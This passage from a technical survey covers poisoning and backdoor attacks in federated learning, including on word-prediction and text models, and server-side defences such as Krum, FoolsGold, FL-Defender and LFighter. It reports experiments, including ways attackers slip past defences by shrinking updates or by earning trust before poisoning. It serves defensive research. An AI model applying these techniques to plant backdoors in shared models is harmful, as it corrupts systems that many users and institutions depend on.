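Attackers who work together train towards the same rule, so their updates may resemble one another more than honest updates do, which gives the server another clue. Dao and colleagues found that when several attackers scaled their updates in the same round, the scaled updates lay far from the honest ones but close to each other. A server that looks for isolated outliers could mistake such a cluster for agreement.

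How closely attackers' updates resemble one another depends on the attackers' data. Jebreel and Domingo-Ferrer found a strong resemblance on MNIST, where images of the same digit vary little. Dao and colleagues report that attackers with different datasets tend to send updates in different directions, and that some earlier experiments, including those of Bagdasaryan and colleagues, gave every attacker the same data. Those experiments probably overstate how similar real attackers' updates would be. Honest clients with similar data also send similar updates, so a server that penalises similarity will sometimes penalise honest clients.

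A third possible trace is inside the network. The output layer receives only activations, so a backdoored model must contain some neuron, or combination of neurons, that responds to the trigger. In the word-prediction model of Bagdasaryan and colleagues, for example, 94% of the parameters are word embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent each word. A client changes only the embeddings of words in its own data, so training on a rare trigger sentence changes parameters that few honest clients change. The trace is harder to find in an image network. Some neurons may activate for a white square but not for ordinary pictures, but the server can't identify them without having the square to test.

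### Fixed, optimised, semantic and distributed triggers

The attacker chooses a fixed trigger, such as the white square, in advance. The model does not yet associate it with the target class, so the error on triggered images starts out large, as in the 41-degree case.

To make an optimised trigger, the attacker uses the current shared model to compute a pattern that already pushes images towards the target class. Dao and colleagues found that such triggers could succeed on up to 60% of CIFAR-10 test images before the attacker had poisoned anything. The attacker then has less to teach the model, so his update is less unusual. In the dog example, suppose the model already gives marked dogs probabilities of 0.3 for dog, 0.6 for cat and 0.1 for plane. The client's average error is then (−0.18, 0.08, 0.10), which is about 15 degrees from an honest client's instead of 41. Small greyscale images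 leave less room to compute a good pattern, and on FEMNIST one of the two optimised attacks that Dao and colleagues tested did worse than a fixed pattern.

*Beyond Corner Patches* argues that artificial patches are easier for a server to isolate than semantic triggers, such as sunglasses, because patches don't look like anything in the honest data. A network that already recognises sunglasses may also need less change in its early layers than one that has to learn a new pattern, although this would depend on the task. Because the malicious clients in the paper's attack use a semantic trigger and also train to keep their models close to the shared one, either choice could explain why their updates look ordinary.

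With a distributed trigger, several clients each train on one piece of a larger pattern, and the attacker later shows the model the complete pattern. Researchers have often said that this makes backdoors stronger and harder to detect. Lian, Zeng and Wang (2026), in *Splitting the Trigger or Adding Attackers?*, point out that researchers usually compare four attackers who each use a piece with one attacker who uses the whole trigger, so the number of attackers changes as well as the trigger. They added the missing case, in which four attackers all use the whole trigger.

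Most of the advantage of split-trigger attacks came from having more attackers. Adding attackers raised the success rate by an average of 7.5 to 83.4 points, depending on the setting. Splitting the trigger among the same attackers changed it by −16.5 to +18.5 points when both versions were equally tuned. Filters that inspect individual updates also accepted split-trigger updates about as often as whole-trigger ones, or less often. In terms of the two-part loss, this is probably because each client still relabels the same number of images, so splitting the trigger does not reduce $\beta$.

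Splitting the trigger changes what the model learns. Lian, Zeng and Wang tested each piece on its own. In models trained on pieces, the best single piece was typically 86% as effective as the whole trigger, compared with 19% in models trained on the whole trigger. The clients had taught the model several small triggers that each worked fairly well alone, so a test that uses only the complete pattern misses most of them.

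Dao and colleagues compared five attacks on plain FedAvg. Malicious clients made up 10% of the total and were chosen at random, just as honest clients were. They poisoned the model for 300 rounds after it had converged, then honest clients alone trained it for another 300. The table gives the average success rate over the last 30 rounds of the attack, and the number of rounds afterwards in which the success rate stayed above 50%. Edge-case triggers are unusual images from outside the normal training data.

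| Trigger | CIFAR-10: success | CIFAR-10: rounds above 50% | FEMNIST: success | FEMNIST: rounds above 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed pattern | 58.2% | 263 | 65.2% | 48 |
| Distributed pattern | 37.8% | 0 | 0.2% | 0 |
| Edge-case images | 46.6% | 0 | 91.6% | 198 |
| Optimised (A3FL) | 96.9% | 299 | 60.1% | 40 |
| Optimised (IBA) | 100.0% | 299 | 97.6% | 299 |

The distributed trigger did badly here even though it had as many attackers as the others. Dao and colleagues attribute this to random selection, since the clients that hold the different pieces rarely train in the same round. Lian, Zeng and Wang found that small image networks often failed to learn the pieces when malicious clients trained only briefly, and that the gap closed when those clients trained for longer. This could partly explain the 0.2% result on FEMNIST, where Dao and colleagues used a small network.

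The 50% threshold can also be misleading. The edge-case attack on CIFAR-10 peaked at 50.5%, so even a slight drop would end its measured lifespan. If an optimised trigger can fool an unpoisoned model more than half the time, a success rate above 50% doesn't prove that the backdoor has survived.

### Why backdoors fade

Honest clients train directly against flipped labels but rarely against a backdoor. A backdoor can still fade after the attackers leave, because it relies on parameters that the model also uses for its other predictions, and honest training continues to change them.

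Dao and colleagues offer an explanation for how a backdoor that uses a fixed pattern can stop working. The model has memorised a link between that pattern and the target class, while honest training keeps strengthening the links between natural features and the correct classes. For example, a car with a white square in the corner still has wheels and windows. As those features raise the "car" score, the square may no longer add enough to the "plane" score to make "plane" the winner.

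Honest clients' updates counteract some triggers more directly than others. Bagdasaryan and colleagues found that a backdoor triggered by vertical stripes on a wall worked better than one triggered by green cars. They suggest that green cars are closer to the honest clients' data, so honest updates are more likely to overwrite the backdoor. Word-prediction backdoors also tended to disappear sooner when the trigger was a common phrase, although even a fairly poor one lasted more than 20 rounds. *Enhancing the Effectiveness and Durability of Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning* (2025) applies the same reasoning to attack design, proposing triggers that keep the backdoor task separate from the main task so that honest updates interfere with it less.

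The timing of an attack also affects how long a backdoor lasts. Early in training, honest clients are learning the same common patterns, and their combined update is large enough to overwrite a backdoor. Later, their updates mostly reflect patterns specific to their own data and cancel out when averaged. In a word-prediction run of 10,000 rounds, Bagdasaryan and colleagues found that backdoors planted in the very early rounds vanished quickly, while those planted after round 1,000 tended to last. Dao and colleagues report that a higher server learning rate lets an attacker plant a backdoor faster, but also lets honest updates erase it faster once the attacker leaves.

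The evidence on how often an attacker should take part is more mixed. Lian, Zeng and Wang repeated a scaled attack on CIFAR-10 and let honest clients train for 100 rounds afterwards. Four attackers who each injected the whole trigger once retained 22.8 points more success than one attacker who injected it once. A single attacker who injected it four times came within 6.1 points of the four, so repetition clearly helped. But *STAIN-FL* (2026) reports that continuous poisoning produced a strong backdoor that fell below 25% accuracy within 53 rounds, whereas sparse, gradual poisoning produced one that took 250. A backdoor's strength at the end of an attack therefore poorly predicts how long it will last.

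The *STAIN-FL* result is also hard to reconcile with a simple reading of Fenaux and colleagues, who expect weakly inserted backdoors to be the easiest to remove. But the two claims concern different things, since $\delta$ measures how far malicious updates deviate in one round, while *STAIN-FL* varied the schedule over many rounds. Retraining on a chosen clean dataset may also remove a backdoor differently from honest clients' later updates.

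Many studies can't show whether a backdoor lasts after poisoning ends because they stop measuring too soon. Of the 19 studies of distributed and coordinated backdoors that Lian, Zeng and Wang reviewed, 12 reported no results for training by honest clients alone. Measuring this training only briefly can also mislead. In the CIFAR-10 experiments of Bagdasaryan and colleagues, backdoor accuracy dropped after the attack and then rose again with no further poisoning. They explain that the attacker had found a backdoored model close to the shared one, surrounded by models without the backdoor. Honest updates first moved the shared model to one of these, and further training often brought it back to a model with the backdoor.

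## Defences that compare clients with one another

In each round, the server receives many updates to the same model, so it can compare them to find suspicious ones. Krum, the median and the trimmed mean discount updates that are far from the rest, on the assumption that most clients are honest and send similar updates. FoolsGold instead discounts clients whose updates are too similar, on the assumption that attackers resemble one another more than honest clients do.

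### Krum and multi-Krum

Krum chooses one client's update and discards the others. Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017), in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning*, designed it for clients that may send anything, through malice or a fault. They first considered a simpler rule, which picks the update with the smallest total squared distance to the others, and showed that two attackers can defeat it. Suppose five honest clients send 0.9, 1.0, 1.0, 1.1 and 1.2 for one parameter. One attacker sends 1,000, which pulls the average far from the honest values, and the second attacker sends that average, about 167.5. The average of a set of points has the smallest total squared distance to them, so the server picks 167.5.

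Krum avoids this by ignoring distant updates when it scores a client. Let $n$ be the number of updates and $f$ the assumed maximum number of malicious ones.

1. For each update $\Delta_i$, the server finds the $n-f-2$ other updates closest to it, the set $N_i$.
2. It adds up the squared distances to those neighbours:

$$s(i) = \sum_{j \in N_i} \lVert \Delta_i - \Delta_j \rVert^2$$

3. It applies the update with the lowest score to the shared model.

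In the example, $n$ is 7 and $f$ is 2, so each score covers three neighbours. An honest client that sent 1.0 scores 0.02, while the attacker, which sent 167.5, scores more than 80,000.

Using a single update wastes the work of every other honest client, so multi-Krum averages several. In the original version, the server picks one update with Krum, removes it from the list and repeats. With 20 clients and 4 expected attackers, Blanchard and colleagues' conditions allow at most nine picks. A version that needs less computation scores the updates once and averages those with the lowest scores. Blanchard and colleagues left open whether their guarantee extends to this version, and *Byzantine Machine Learning Made Easy by Resilient Averaging of Momentums* (2022) later proved a slightly altered form robust.

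The original guarantee requires $2f + 2 < n$, which permits 8 attackers among 20 clients. It also requires the honest updates to be independent draws from one distribution centred on the true gradient, and to lie close to that gradient. For 20 clients and 4 attackers, the typical distance must be less than about a tenth of the gradient's length. This condition becomes harder to meet as training converges, because the gradient shrinks while the noise remains. Non-IID data violates the single-distribution assumption from the start.

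Even when the guarantee holds, it offers little protection against backdoors. It ensures that training reaches a region where the honest clients' loss is almost flat, but a backdoored model that classifies ordinary pictures correctly can also be in such a region.

Krum measures distance over the whole update, so it easily excludes an attacker who enlarges their update. Flipped labels in a large network are much harder to detect this way. In the ResNet18 comparison by Jebreel and colleagues, the output layer accounted for only about 0.2% of the squared distance between the honest and flipped updates, although the exact share depends on what they counted as part of the update.

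### The median and the trimmed mean

Yin, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning*, analysed two rules that treat each parameter separately. The coordinate-wise median takes the middle of the clients' values for parameter $k$:

$$g_k = \mathrm{med}\{\Delta_{1,k}, \ldots, \Delta_{m,k}\}$$

The trimmed mean drops the largest and the smallest values, a share $\beta$ of the clients at each end, and averages the set $U_k$ that remains:

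$$g_k = \frac{1}{(1-2\beta)m} \sum_{x \in U_k} x$$

With 20 clients and $\beta = 0.2$, the trimmed mean drops the four highest and four lowest values and averages the remaining twelve. In the seven-client example, the median is 1.1, and the trimmed mean is also 1.1 if the server drops two values at each end.

Both rules need an honest majority, and the trimmed mean also needs $\beta$ to be at least the share of attackers, or some of their extreme values will survive. Yin and colleagues assume that all clients draw their data from one distribution. If $\alpha$ is the share of malicious clients, $m$ the number of clients and $n$ now the number of examples each holds, the error of the trimmed mean is of the order

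$$\frac{\alpha}{\sqrt{n}} + \frac{1}{\sqrt{nm}}$$

apart from logarithmic factors. They prove that no method can do better on strongly convex problems, a well-behaved class of losses with a single minimum. The attackers' contribution, the first term, shrinks as clients collect more data because the honest values draw together and leave less room to hide. The values of non-IID clients don't draw together, however much data each one has.

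This expression does not include the size of the model. *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Optimal Statistical Rates and Privacy Guarantees* (2022) reports that, under weaker assumptions about the noise, the attackers' effect on both rules can grow with the square root of the number of parameters, which is about 3,300 for a model with eleven million parameters. The best possible rules avoid this factor.

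In an ideal case, the median would stop label flipping completely. In the earlier example with 20% of dogs mislabelled, FedAvg stalls when the error at the dog neuron is −0.2 for honest clients and 0.8 for malicious ones, because these errors average to zero across all clients. The median error is −0.2, so the server keeps moving the model towards the honest labels until the honest clients have no error left.

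Honest clients don't all send the same value. If 4 of 20 clients send values above all the honest ones, the median lies between the tenth and eleventh of the 16 honest values instead of between the eighth and ninth. If the honest values follow a bell curve, this raises the median by about 0.3 standard deviations. Attackers can therefore move the median further when honest clients differ more.

A shift of that size probably matters more for a backdoor than for label flipping. Honest clients' updates counteract flipped labels but rarely counteract a trigger, so small shifts in the attacker's favour can build up over many rounds.

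### How Krum fared against each attack

Eslami Abyane, Zhu and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Understanding Quality Challenges of the Federated Learning for Neural Networks*, tested these rules against both attacks. They divided CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST among 100 clients, ten of which trained in each round, and repeated every configuration ten times. The label flippers chose false labels at random. The backdoor attackers added a pixel pattern to their images and multiplied their updates by ten.

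The backdoor figures in the table are averages over three shares of malicious clients (10%, 30% and 50%) and three degrees of non-IID data. The last column gives overall accuracy with 30% of clients flipping labels on moderately non-IID data.

| Aggregation rule | Backdoor success, CIFAR-10 | Backdoor success, Fashion-MNIST | Accuracy under label flipping, CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FedAvg | 95.2% | 99.9% | 66.8% |
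| Median | 90.7% | 82.4% | 54.1% |
| Trimmed mean | 93.6% | 99.7% | 59.0% |
| Krum | 4.3% | 1.7% | 41.0% |

Krum was by far the best rule against the backdoor and the worst against label flipping, where plain averaging beat all three defences. Part of Krum's deficit comes from using only one client's update per round, which lowers accuracy even without an attack. On the same data, Krum reached about 61% accuracy when it blocked almost all of an attack that reversed the direction of updates. Label flipping therefore lowered its accuracy by roughly another 20 points.

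Multiplying the malicious updates by ten explains much of the backdoor result, because it moves them far from the honest updates and ten times further from one another. This is probably why Krum worked even when half the clients were malicious. Random relabelling leaves updates at an ordinary length, and Eslami Abyane and colleagues suggest that the robust rules can't distinguish updates that are unusual because of the attack from those that are unusual because of the client's data.

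Random client selection made the median less effective as a defence. With 30 malicious clients out of 100 and ten selected per round, attackers fill at least five of the ten places in about 14% of rounds, leaving no honest majority.

*Attack of the Tails* (Wang, Sreenivasan and colleagues, 2020) showed on CIFAR-10 that Krum loses its advantage if the attacker keeps his update short. The attacker labelled pictures of Southwest Airlines planes as trucks and took part in every tenth round. When he just trained on the poisoned data, Krum and multi-Krum usually rejected his updates because they were too long. He then used projected gradient descent, periodically moving his model back to within a fixed distance of the shared one. With a carefully tuned distance, his updates passed both rules.

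When Krum accepts an update like this, the attacker does not need to enlarge it, because Krum discards every other client's update and the attacker's model becomes the shared model. Wang and colleagues found that Krum could strengthen the attack.

### Honest clients with unusual data

A rule that rejects updates far from the rest will also reject updates from honest clients whose data is rare. Wang and colleagues tested this by dividing the Southwest pictures among the attacker and ten honest clients, out of 200 clients. Krum never selected an update from any of the eleven. Multi-Krum occasionally selected one, but only when several honest clients with Southwest pictures trained in the same round, so that their updates had similar neighbours.

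To measure how this affected the model, Wang and colleagues ran a second experiment. They divided CIFAR-10 evenly at random among 90 clients, all of which trained in every round, and gave one honest client 588 extra, correctly labelled pictures of WOW Airlines planes. The attacker poisoned 50 consecutive rounds with Southwest planes labelled as trucks. Krum excluded both the attacker and the honest client with the WOW pictures, so the backdoor failed, but the model also performed poorly on WOW planes. With no defence, the model learned from both clients.

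This honest client was an extreme case. An even split of CIFAR-10 gives each client about 560 pictures, so more than half of this client's pictures were of a kind no other client had. A client with only a few unusual pictures would stand out less. But the experiment shows that Krum blocked the attacker for a reason that applied equally to an honest client, and a stricter threshold would not separate the two.

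A related problem arises when only a few institutions take part. Eslami Abyane and colleagues trained a classifier for Alzheimer's disease on brain scans from six medical centres, with no attackers. Krum's final accuracy varied by 15 points between its best and worst runs, while the other rules all reached about 75%. The researchers suggest this is because the centres use different scanners and Krum follows one centre at a time. *Robust and Personalized Federated Learning for Aircraft-Engine Prognostics* (2026) reports that Krum cut backdoor success by an order of magnitude on aircraft-engine data, but that within a given run it tended to choose the same client whatever the attack. A model trained that way reflects one operator's data, and the others contribute almost nothing.

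### FoolsGold

An honest majority among the clients doesn't guarantee an honest majority for every class. In *Mitigating Sybils in Federated Learning Poisoning*, Fung, Yoon and Beschastnikh (2018) gave each of ten honest clients a different MNIST digit, so only one client had pictures of ones. They added sybils, which are clients that one attacker controls under several identities, and gave them pictures of ones labelled as sevens. A single sybil made the model read 35.9% of ones as sevens, and two raised this to 96.2%. With two sybils, the attacker controlled two of the twelve clients but two of the three that had pictures of ones. The result fits the earlier calculation, in which the model's answer changes once false labels outnumber true ones.

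Fung and colleagues designed FoolsGold for attackers of this kind. It works as follows:

1. The server adds up all the updates that each client has sent so far, $H_i = \sum_t \Delta_{i,t}$. Any single update depends heavily on which examples the client happened to draw, and summing over rounds smooths this out.
2. For every pair of clients, it computes the cosine similarity of these totals, the cosine of the angle between them. It concentrates on the parameters that matter most to the model's predictions, which Jebreel and Domingo-Ferrer describe as the weights of the last layer.
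3. It lowers the learning rate of clients whose totals point in similar directions and leaves the rate of more distinctive clients close to normal.

The server doesn't have to guess the number of attackers, who may even outnumber the honest clients. But each class must appear in at least one honest client's data.

Both attacks can trigger FoolsGold because the attackers' updates resemble one another. Label flippers all push the same two output neurons in the opposite direction from honest clients, and backdoor attackers all train towards the same rule. Fung and colleagues report that FoolsGold reduces both attacks. It does not measure the length of an update, so an enlarged update looks no more suspicious than a short one. Fung and colleagues leave enlarged updates to defences that measure size.

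FoolsGold detects attackers by the similarity of their updates, so it cannot detect a lone attacker. It can also miss attackers whose data differ and penalise honest clients whose data are alike. *Towards Sybil Resilience in Decentralized Learning* (2023) points out that the number of comparisons grows with the square of the number of clients. Twenty clients make 190 pairs, but a thousand make almost 500,000. The server also has to store a running total of each client's updates.

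Comparisons between FoolsGold and multi-Krum also need care, because Fung and colleagues describe multi-Krum as removing the $f$ updates furthest from the mean, whereas Blanchard and colleagues defined it using a nearest-neighbour score. Results reported for multi-Krum in different papers may therefore refer to different rules.

### FL-Defender

FL-Defender, the method that Jebreel and Domingo-Ferrer designed for both attacks, also relies on an honest majority, but it compares clients only by their output layers, where the attacks are most visible. In each round, the server takes the following steps:

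1. It extracts the output-layer gradient $\nabla_i$ from each client's update and computes the cosine similarity of every pair:

$$c_{ij} = \frac{\nabla_i \cdot \nabla_j}{\lVert \nabla_i \rVert\, \lVert \nabla_j \rVert}$$

Each client now has a list of numbers that describes how closely it agrees with each of the others. Enlarging an update doesn't change these numbers.

2. It compresses each list to two numbers, $p_i$, with principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which the lists vary most.
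3. It takes the median of each of the two numbers across clients to find a centre, $C$. If most clients are honest, the centre should lie among them.
4. It computes the cosine similarity between $p_i$ and $C$ and adds it to the client's running total, $H_i$.
5. It subtracts the first quartile of all the totals, $Q_1$, replaces negative results with zero and divides by the largest result:

$$\gamma_i = \frac{\max(0,\ H_i - Q_1)}{\max_j (H_j - Q_1)}$$

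6. It averages the clients' models with these trust scores as weights:

$$w_{t+1} = \frac{\sum_i \gamma_i\, w_{t+1}^i}{\sum_i \gamma_i}$$

Comparing clients' lists of similarities doesn't require honest clients to be as alike as comparing their updates directly does. Two honest clients with different data may send rather different gradients but still have much the same similarities to the other clients. In the plots described earlier, label flippers among non-IID clients still stood out when these compressed similarities were used as features.

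The quartile in step 5 limits how many attackers the defence can exclude. A quarter of the clients fall below it in every round, so with 20 clients, about five get no weight even when nobody is attacking. Jebreel and Domingo-Ferrer tested at most four attackers, which is within this limit. If more than a quarter of the clients were malicious, some attackers would keep their influence even if the scores ranked every client correctly. The honest clients it rejects would also tend to be those with the most unusual data, as with Krum.

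The running totals also create a problem that did not arise in the experiments, because all 20 clients trained in every round. In a large deployment, the server selects clients at random, and a client that has trained only twice has had little chance to build up a total. It would probably fall below the quartile and receive no weight, even if it was honest. Attackers could also exploit the history. *EnCAgg* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) considers malicious clients that send honest updates in some rounds to earn trust and poisoned updates in others. An attacker who did this against FL-Defender could keep some weight for the first few poisoned rounds, which may be enough to plant a strong backdoor.

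### FL-Defender against both attacks

Jebreel and Domingo-Ferrer compared FL-Defender with FedAvg and four of the defences above, using 20 clients of which none, two or four were malicious. They tested the dog-to-cat flip on CIFAR-10 and a positive-to-negative flip on IMDB, a set of 50,000 film reviews. They also tested two backdoors triggered by the white square, one that made the model classify cars as planes in CIFAR-10 and one that made it classify nines as zeros in MNIST. All attackers followed the normal training procedure and sent their updates unaltered.

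CIFAR-10 had both an IID and a non-IID version, while IMDB was IID and MNIST was non-IID. The IMDB model had about twelve million parameters, slightly more than the ResNet18 used for CIFAR-10. The MNIST model was far smaller. The table shows the attack success rate for label flipping, averaged over the last ten rounds of training.

| Aggregation rule | CIFAR-10 IID, 4 attackers | CIFAR-10 non-IID, no attackers | CIFAR-10 non-IID, 4 attackers | IMDB, 4 attackers |
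|---|---|---|---|---|
| FedAvg | 33.6% | 14.9% | 29.6% | 54.0% |
| Median | 25.3% | 13.6% | 32.3% | 43.7% |
| Trimmed mean | 31.6% | 14.8% | 33.6% | 46.2% |
| Multi-Krum | 37.7% | 15.5% | 51.5% | 69.6% |
| FoolsGold | 16.4% | 21.4% | 25.5% | 13.6% |
| FL-Defender | 15.0% | 11.8% | 16.6% | 13.6% |

Multi-Krum did worse than no defence in all three attacks. On non-IID CIFAR-10 without attackers, it did no visible harm and recognised 65.9% of dogs. With four attackers, this fell to 21.5%, compared with 44.2% for FedAvg. Jebreel and Domingo-Ferrer attribute the failure to comparing all the layers, which leads the server to reject honest clients and accept malicious ones.

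Each honest client that multi-Krum rejects increases the attackers' share of the average. They start with 4 of 20 clients, or 20%. If the server averages nine updates, including all four malicious ones, their share rises to 44%, which is enough to flip the model's answer on all but the clearest images of dogs. Non-IID data makes this worse because a client with unusually many images of dogs may look like an outlier, and its update does the most to counteract the false labels.

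The median reduced the effect of label flipping on IID data, but on non-IID data it did slightly worse than FedAvg. This fits the argument that attackers can shift the median further when honest clients' updates differ more. But the gap is only 2.7 points, and it could be noise, because Jebreel and Domingo-Ferrer don't report how much results varied across repeated runs.

FoolsGold had a mediocre rate of 25.5% on non-IID CIFAR-10 with four attackers, but its rate was already 21.4% without them. The attackers added only about 4 points, slightly less than they added under FL-Defender. Most of the damage came from the defence. Without attackers, the model trained with FoolsGold recognised 52.9% of dogs, compared with 66.7% with FedAvg, presumably because FoolsGold penalised honest clients with similar data.

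FoolsGold matched FedAvg on IID data when nobody attacked, although one might expect it to do worst there because all honest clients are alike. Perhaps penalising clients does harm only when the penalties are unequal, because the model then loses classes it needs. On IMDB, FoolsGold and FL-Defender both brought the attack's success rate down to about its level without an attack. Jebreel and Domingo-Ferrer call this FoolsGold's ideal setting because the honest clients' reviews varied, the attackers' updates were very similar, and a task with two classes has no unrelated output neurons to obscure the signal.

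The backdoor results depended much more on the dataset. On non-IID MNIST with four attackers, FoolsGold and FL-Defender performed about as well as FedAvg did without an attack, while the backdoor succeeded almost every time against the other rules. Attackers' updates are very similar on MNIST, which FoolsGold requires. On IID CIFAR-10, whose images vary much more, FoolsGold failed along with the other rules, and only FL-Defender came close to the level without an attack.

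Multi-Krum failed here, whereas Krum succeeded in the tests by Eslami Abyane and colleagues. The two rules are not identical, but the attacks also differed in the length of the malicious updates, the property that Krum measures best. The attackers in the Krum tests multiplied their updates by ten, while those in the Multi-Krum tests left theirs at their natural length. The low backdoor success rates under Krum therefore mainly show that it can reject enlarged updates.

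No method handled the backdoor well on non-IID CIFAR-10. FL-Defender lowered the attack's success rate more than the others and preserved accuracy on ordinary images, but the attack still worked. With the same kind of data and the same number of attackers, FL-Defender had kept the success rate of label flipping within 5 percentage points of the rate without an attack. Jebreel and Domingo-Ferrer blame the combination of a large model and differences between clients, which hides the trace of a backdoor, already fainter than that of label flipping.

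## Defences that look for flipped labels in the output layer

FL-Defender compares clients across the whole output layer, although a dog-to-cat flip acts directly on only two of the layer's ten neurons. The other eight add differences between clients that are unrelated to the attack. Jebreel and colleagues found that the angle between honest and flipped updates was much wider at the two affected neurons than across the whole layer. They built a defence that first finds those two neurons, then compares clients only there. They described it in 2022 and later published it as *LFighter* (Jebreel, Domingo-Ferrer and colleagues, 2024).

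### How LFighter picks the clients to drop

In each round, the server takes the following steps:

1. It subtracts each client's model from the shared one, divides by the clients' learning rate to get a gradient, and keeps the output-layer part.
2. For each output neuron $i$, it adds up the lengths of all the clients' gradients, $M_i = \sum_k \lVert \nabla_{i,k} \rVert$. The two neurons with the largest totals become the suspected source and target classes.
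3. It extracts each client's gradients for those two neurons and ignores the rest.
4. It splits the clients into two clusters with k-means, an algorithm that groups points around two centres so that the squared distances to the centres are small.
5. It measures how spread out each cluster is. For every client in cluster $c$, it finds the widest angle to any other member, and it averages these angles to get $\bar\theta_c$.
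6. It multiplies the spread by the cluster's share of the $n$ clients:

$$s_c = \frac{n_c}{n}\,\bar\theta_c$$

7. It drops the cluster with the lower score and combines the remaining updates with FedAvg.

A low score means that a cluster is small, tight or both. Attackers are usually a minority, and their gradients tend to point the same way. Suppose the average widest angle is 60 degrees for 16 honest clients and 30 degrees for 4 attackers. The honest cluster scores 0.8 × 60 = 48 and the malicious one 0.2 × 30 = 6, so the server drops the attackers. With ten of each, the scores are 30 and 15, and the server still drops the attackers. With these angles, attackers would have to make up more than two thirds of the clients to avoid being dropped, although Jebreel and colleagues claim protection only up to half.

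The defence doesn't require the number of attackers, but it also doesn't check whether there are any. K-means always returns two clusters and the server drops one, so in every round without an attack it discards updates from honest clients. This did little harm in the experiments, where source-class accuracy without attackers was about as steady as with FedAvg. The server would also drop an honest client whose data was unusual enough to put it in a cluster by itself, because a cluster of one has a widest angle of zero.

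### When each client holds a single class

If every client holds only one class, honest clients form one cluster per class, so splitting them into two makes no sense and LFighter uses a separate procedure. The server picks the two largest neurons for each client, then groups the clients with HDBSCAN, an algorithm that finds dense clusters without being given their number. It averages the gradients within each cluster and finds the neuron with the largest average, which indicates the class that the cluster is training. When two clusters share that neuron, the server drops the smaller one. It also drops any client that fits into no cluster, so it can catch a lone attacker.

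In the MNIST test, ten clients held ones and ten held sevens, and up to half of the clients with sevens relabelled them as ones. If four do so, the ten honest clients with ones and the four malicious clients form separate clusters training the "one" neuron, and the server drops the smaller cluster. The six honest clients with sevens form their own cluster and keep their influence. Because the server compares the malicious cluster with the honest cluster for the target class, the defence could work even if eight of the ten clients with sevens were malicious, as long as the honest clients with ones outnumbered them. But if an honest client were the only client with its class, it would fit into no cluster, and the server would lose that class altogether.

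The server also needs a way to choose which procedure to use. Jebreel and colleagues suggest plotting the gradients, asking clients which classes they hold, or reading the signs of the bias gradients, which are negative for classes that a client holds and positive for the others. Asking clients means trusting the attackers' answers. The signs are harder to fake for an attacker who only changes labels, but they also reveal to the server which classes each client holds, and some clients may want to keep that private.

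### LFighter against label flipping

Jebreel and colleagues tested LFighter with 0 to 50% of clients malicious. They divided MNIST among 100 clients in three ways (IID, Dirichlet with a parameter of 1, and one class per client), CIFAR-10 among 20 clients in the first two ways, and the IMDB film reviews among 20 clients with IID data. The attackers relabelled sevens as ones, dogs as cats, and positive reviews as negative. Based on averages over the last ten rounds, LFighter resisted the attack in all six settings and at every share of attackers.

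On IID MNIST, the median, the trimmed mean and multi-Krum also blocked the attack with up to 40% attackers, and multi-Krum still blocked it at 50%. FoolsGold failed whenever there were any attackers, and the model then classified nearly every seven as a one. On IID CIFAR-10, FoolsGold and LFighter were generally effective, while the other defences did worse as the share of attackers grew.

Jebreel and colleagues attribute FoolsGold's reversal to how much the images vary. Handwritten sevens look much alike, so honest clients with IID data send almost identical output-layer gradients, and FoolsGold penalised them while letting some attackers through. Photographs of dogs vary more, so on CIFAR-10 the honest clients' gradients were less alike than the attackers'. FoolsGold also did better on Dirichlet MNIST than on IID MNIST, as one would expect from this explanation. It did worse again on Dirichlet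 CIFAR-10, because the clients' output layers differed so much that the attackers' agreement on two neurons made little difference.

Rahman and colleagues found the same contrast when 40% of clients swapped all their labels in pairs. Accuracy with FoolsGold, averaged over the rounds, was 70.1% on IID CIFAR-10 but 0.36% on IID MNIST. Random guessing would give 10%, so the MNIST model had evidently learned the attackers' labels. Accuracy was also only 3.6% on MNIST with a Dirichlet split, so a little variety among honest clients doesn't always prevent the failure.

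Jebreel and colleagues also measured how much source-class accuracy varied during training, as the standard deviation divided by the mean, so lower values mean steadier accuracy. All columns except the first are for 40% malicious clients.

| Setting | FedAvg, no attackers | FedAvg | Median | Multi-Krum | FoolsGold | LFighter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, IID | 0.11 | 0.31 | 0.20 | 0.11 | 6.39 | 0.11 |
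| MNIST, Dirichlet | 0.08 | 0.27 | 0.43 | 0.44 | 1.35 | 0.24 |
| MNIST, one class each | 0.27 | 0.77 | 3.07 | none | 0.43 | 0.31 |
| CIFAR-10, IID | 0.13 | 0.26 | 0.31 | 1.25 | 0.40 | 0.14 |
| CIFAR-10, Dirichlet | 0.14 | 0.28 | 0.28 | 0.45 | 0.26 | 0.15 |
| IMDB, IID | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.27 | none | 0.09 | 0.09 |

Multi-Krum has no value in two rows because its source-class accuracy was zero in every round. Jebreel and colleagues write that the attack affected multi-Krum less than most methods when each client held one class. They must be referring to other measures, since the model never classified a seven correctly.

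LFighter's figures worsen with 50% attackers, to 0.21 on IID MNIST and 0.24 on IID CIFAR-10. Jebreel and colleagues say the defence excluded every attacker in the CIFAR-10 case. The jump suggests the server may have dropped the wrong cluster in some rounds. The averages over the last ten rounds would not show this.

### Looking at one neuron over many rounds

Tolpegin and colleagues had already used a single output neuron to look for label flippers in 2020. Their method begins with a suspected source class. The server keeps only the part of each update that belongs to that class's neuron and collects these parts over many rounds. It then rescales every parameter to the same mean and variance, uses principal component analysis to reduce each update to two numbers, and plots the results. The method doesn't require knowing the target class, because relabelling dog images changes the error at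 the dog neuron whatever the new label is.

With 2 to 20% of clients malicious, the malicious updates formed a visibly separate cluster on both CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST. At 2%, only one of the 50 clients was malicious, but its updates could form a cluster because the plots pooled 190 rounds. With five clients per round, that attacker would contribute about 19 of the 950 points. LFighter compares updates within a single round, where it has at most one update from that attacker.

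However, if the server doesn't know the source class, it has to repeat the method's analysis for every class. The algorithm also ends with a plot, so someone still has to decide which cluster is malicious. Tolpegin and colleagues used only IID data. In Rahman and colleagues' comparison, the method was among the best on IID CIFAR-10 but hardly better than FedAvg on Dirichlet CIFAR-10.

### AntiFLipper

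AntiFLipper, the defence that Rahman and colleagues proposed in 2025, doesn't inspect updates at all. Each client tests the shared model on its own labelled data and reports the accuracy. A model trained mostly by honest clients will disagree with false labels, so label flippers should report lower accuracy. The server turns the reports into trust scores as follows:

1. Every client starts with a trust of $1/N$, where $N$ is the number of clients.
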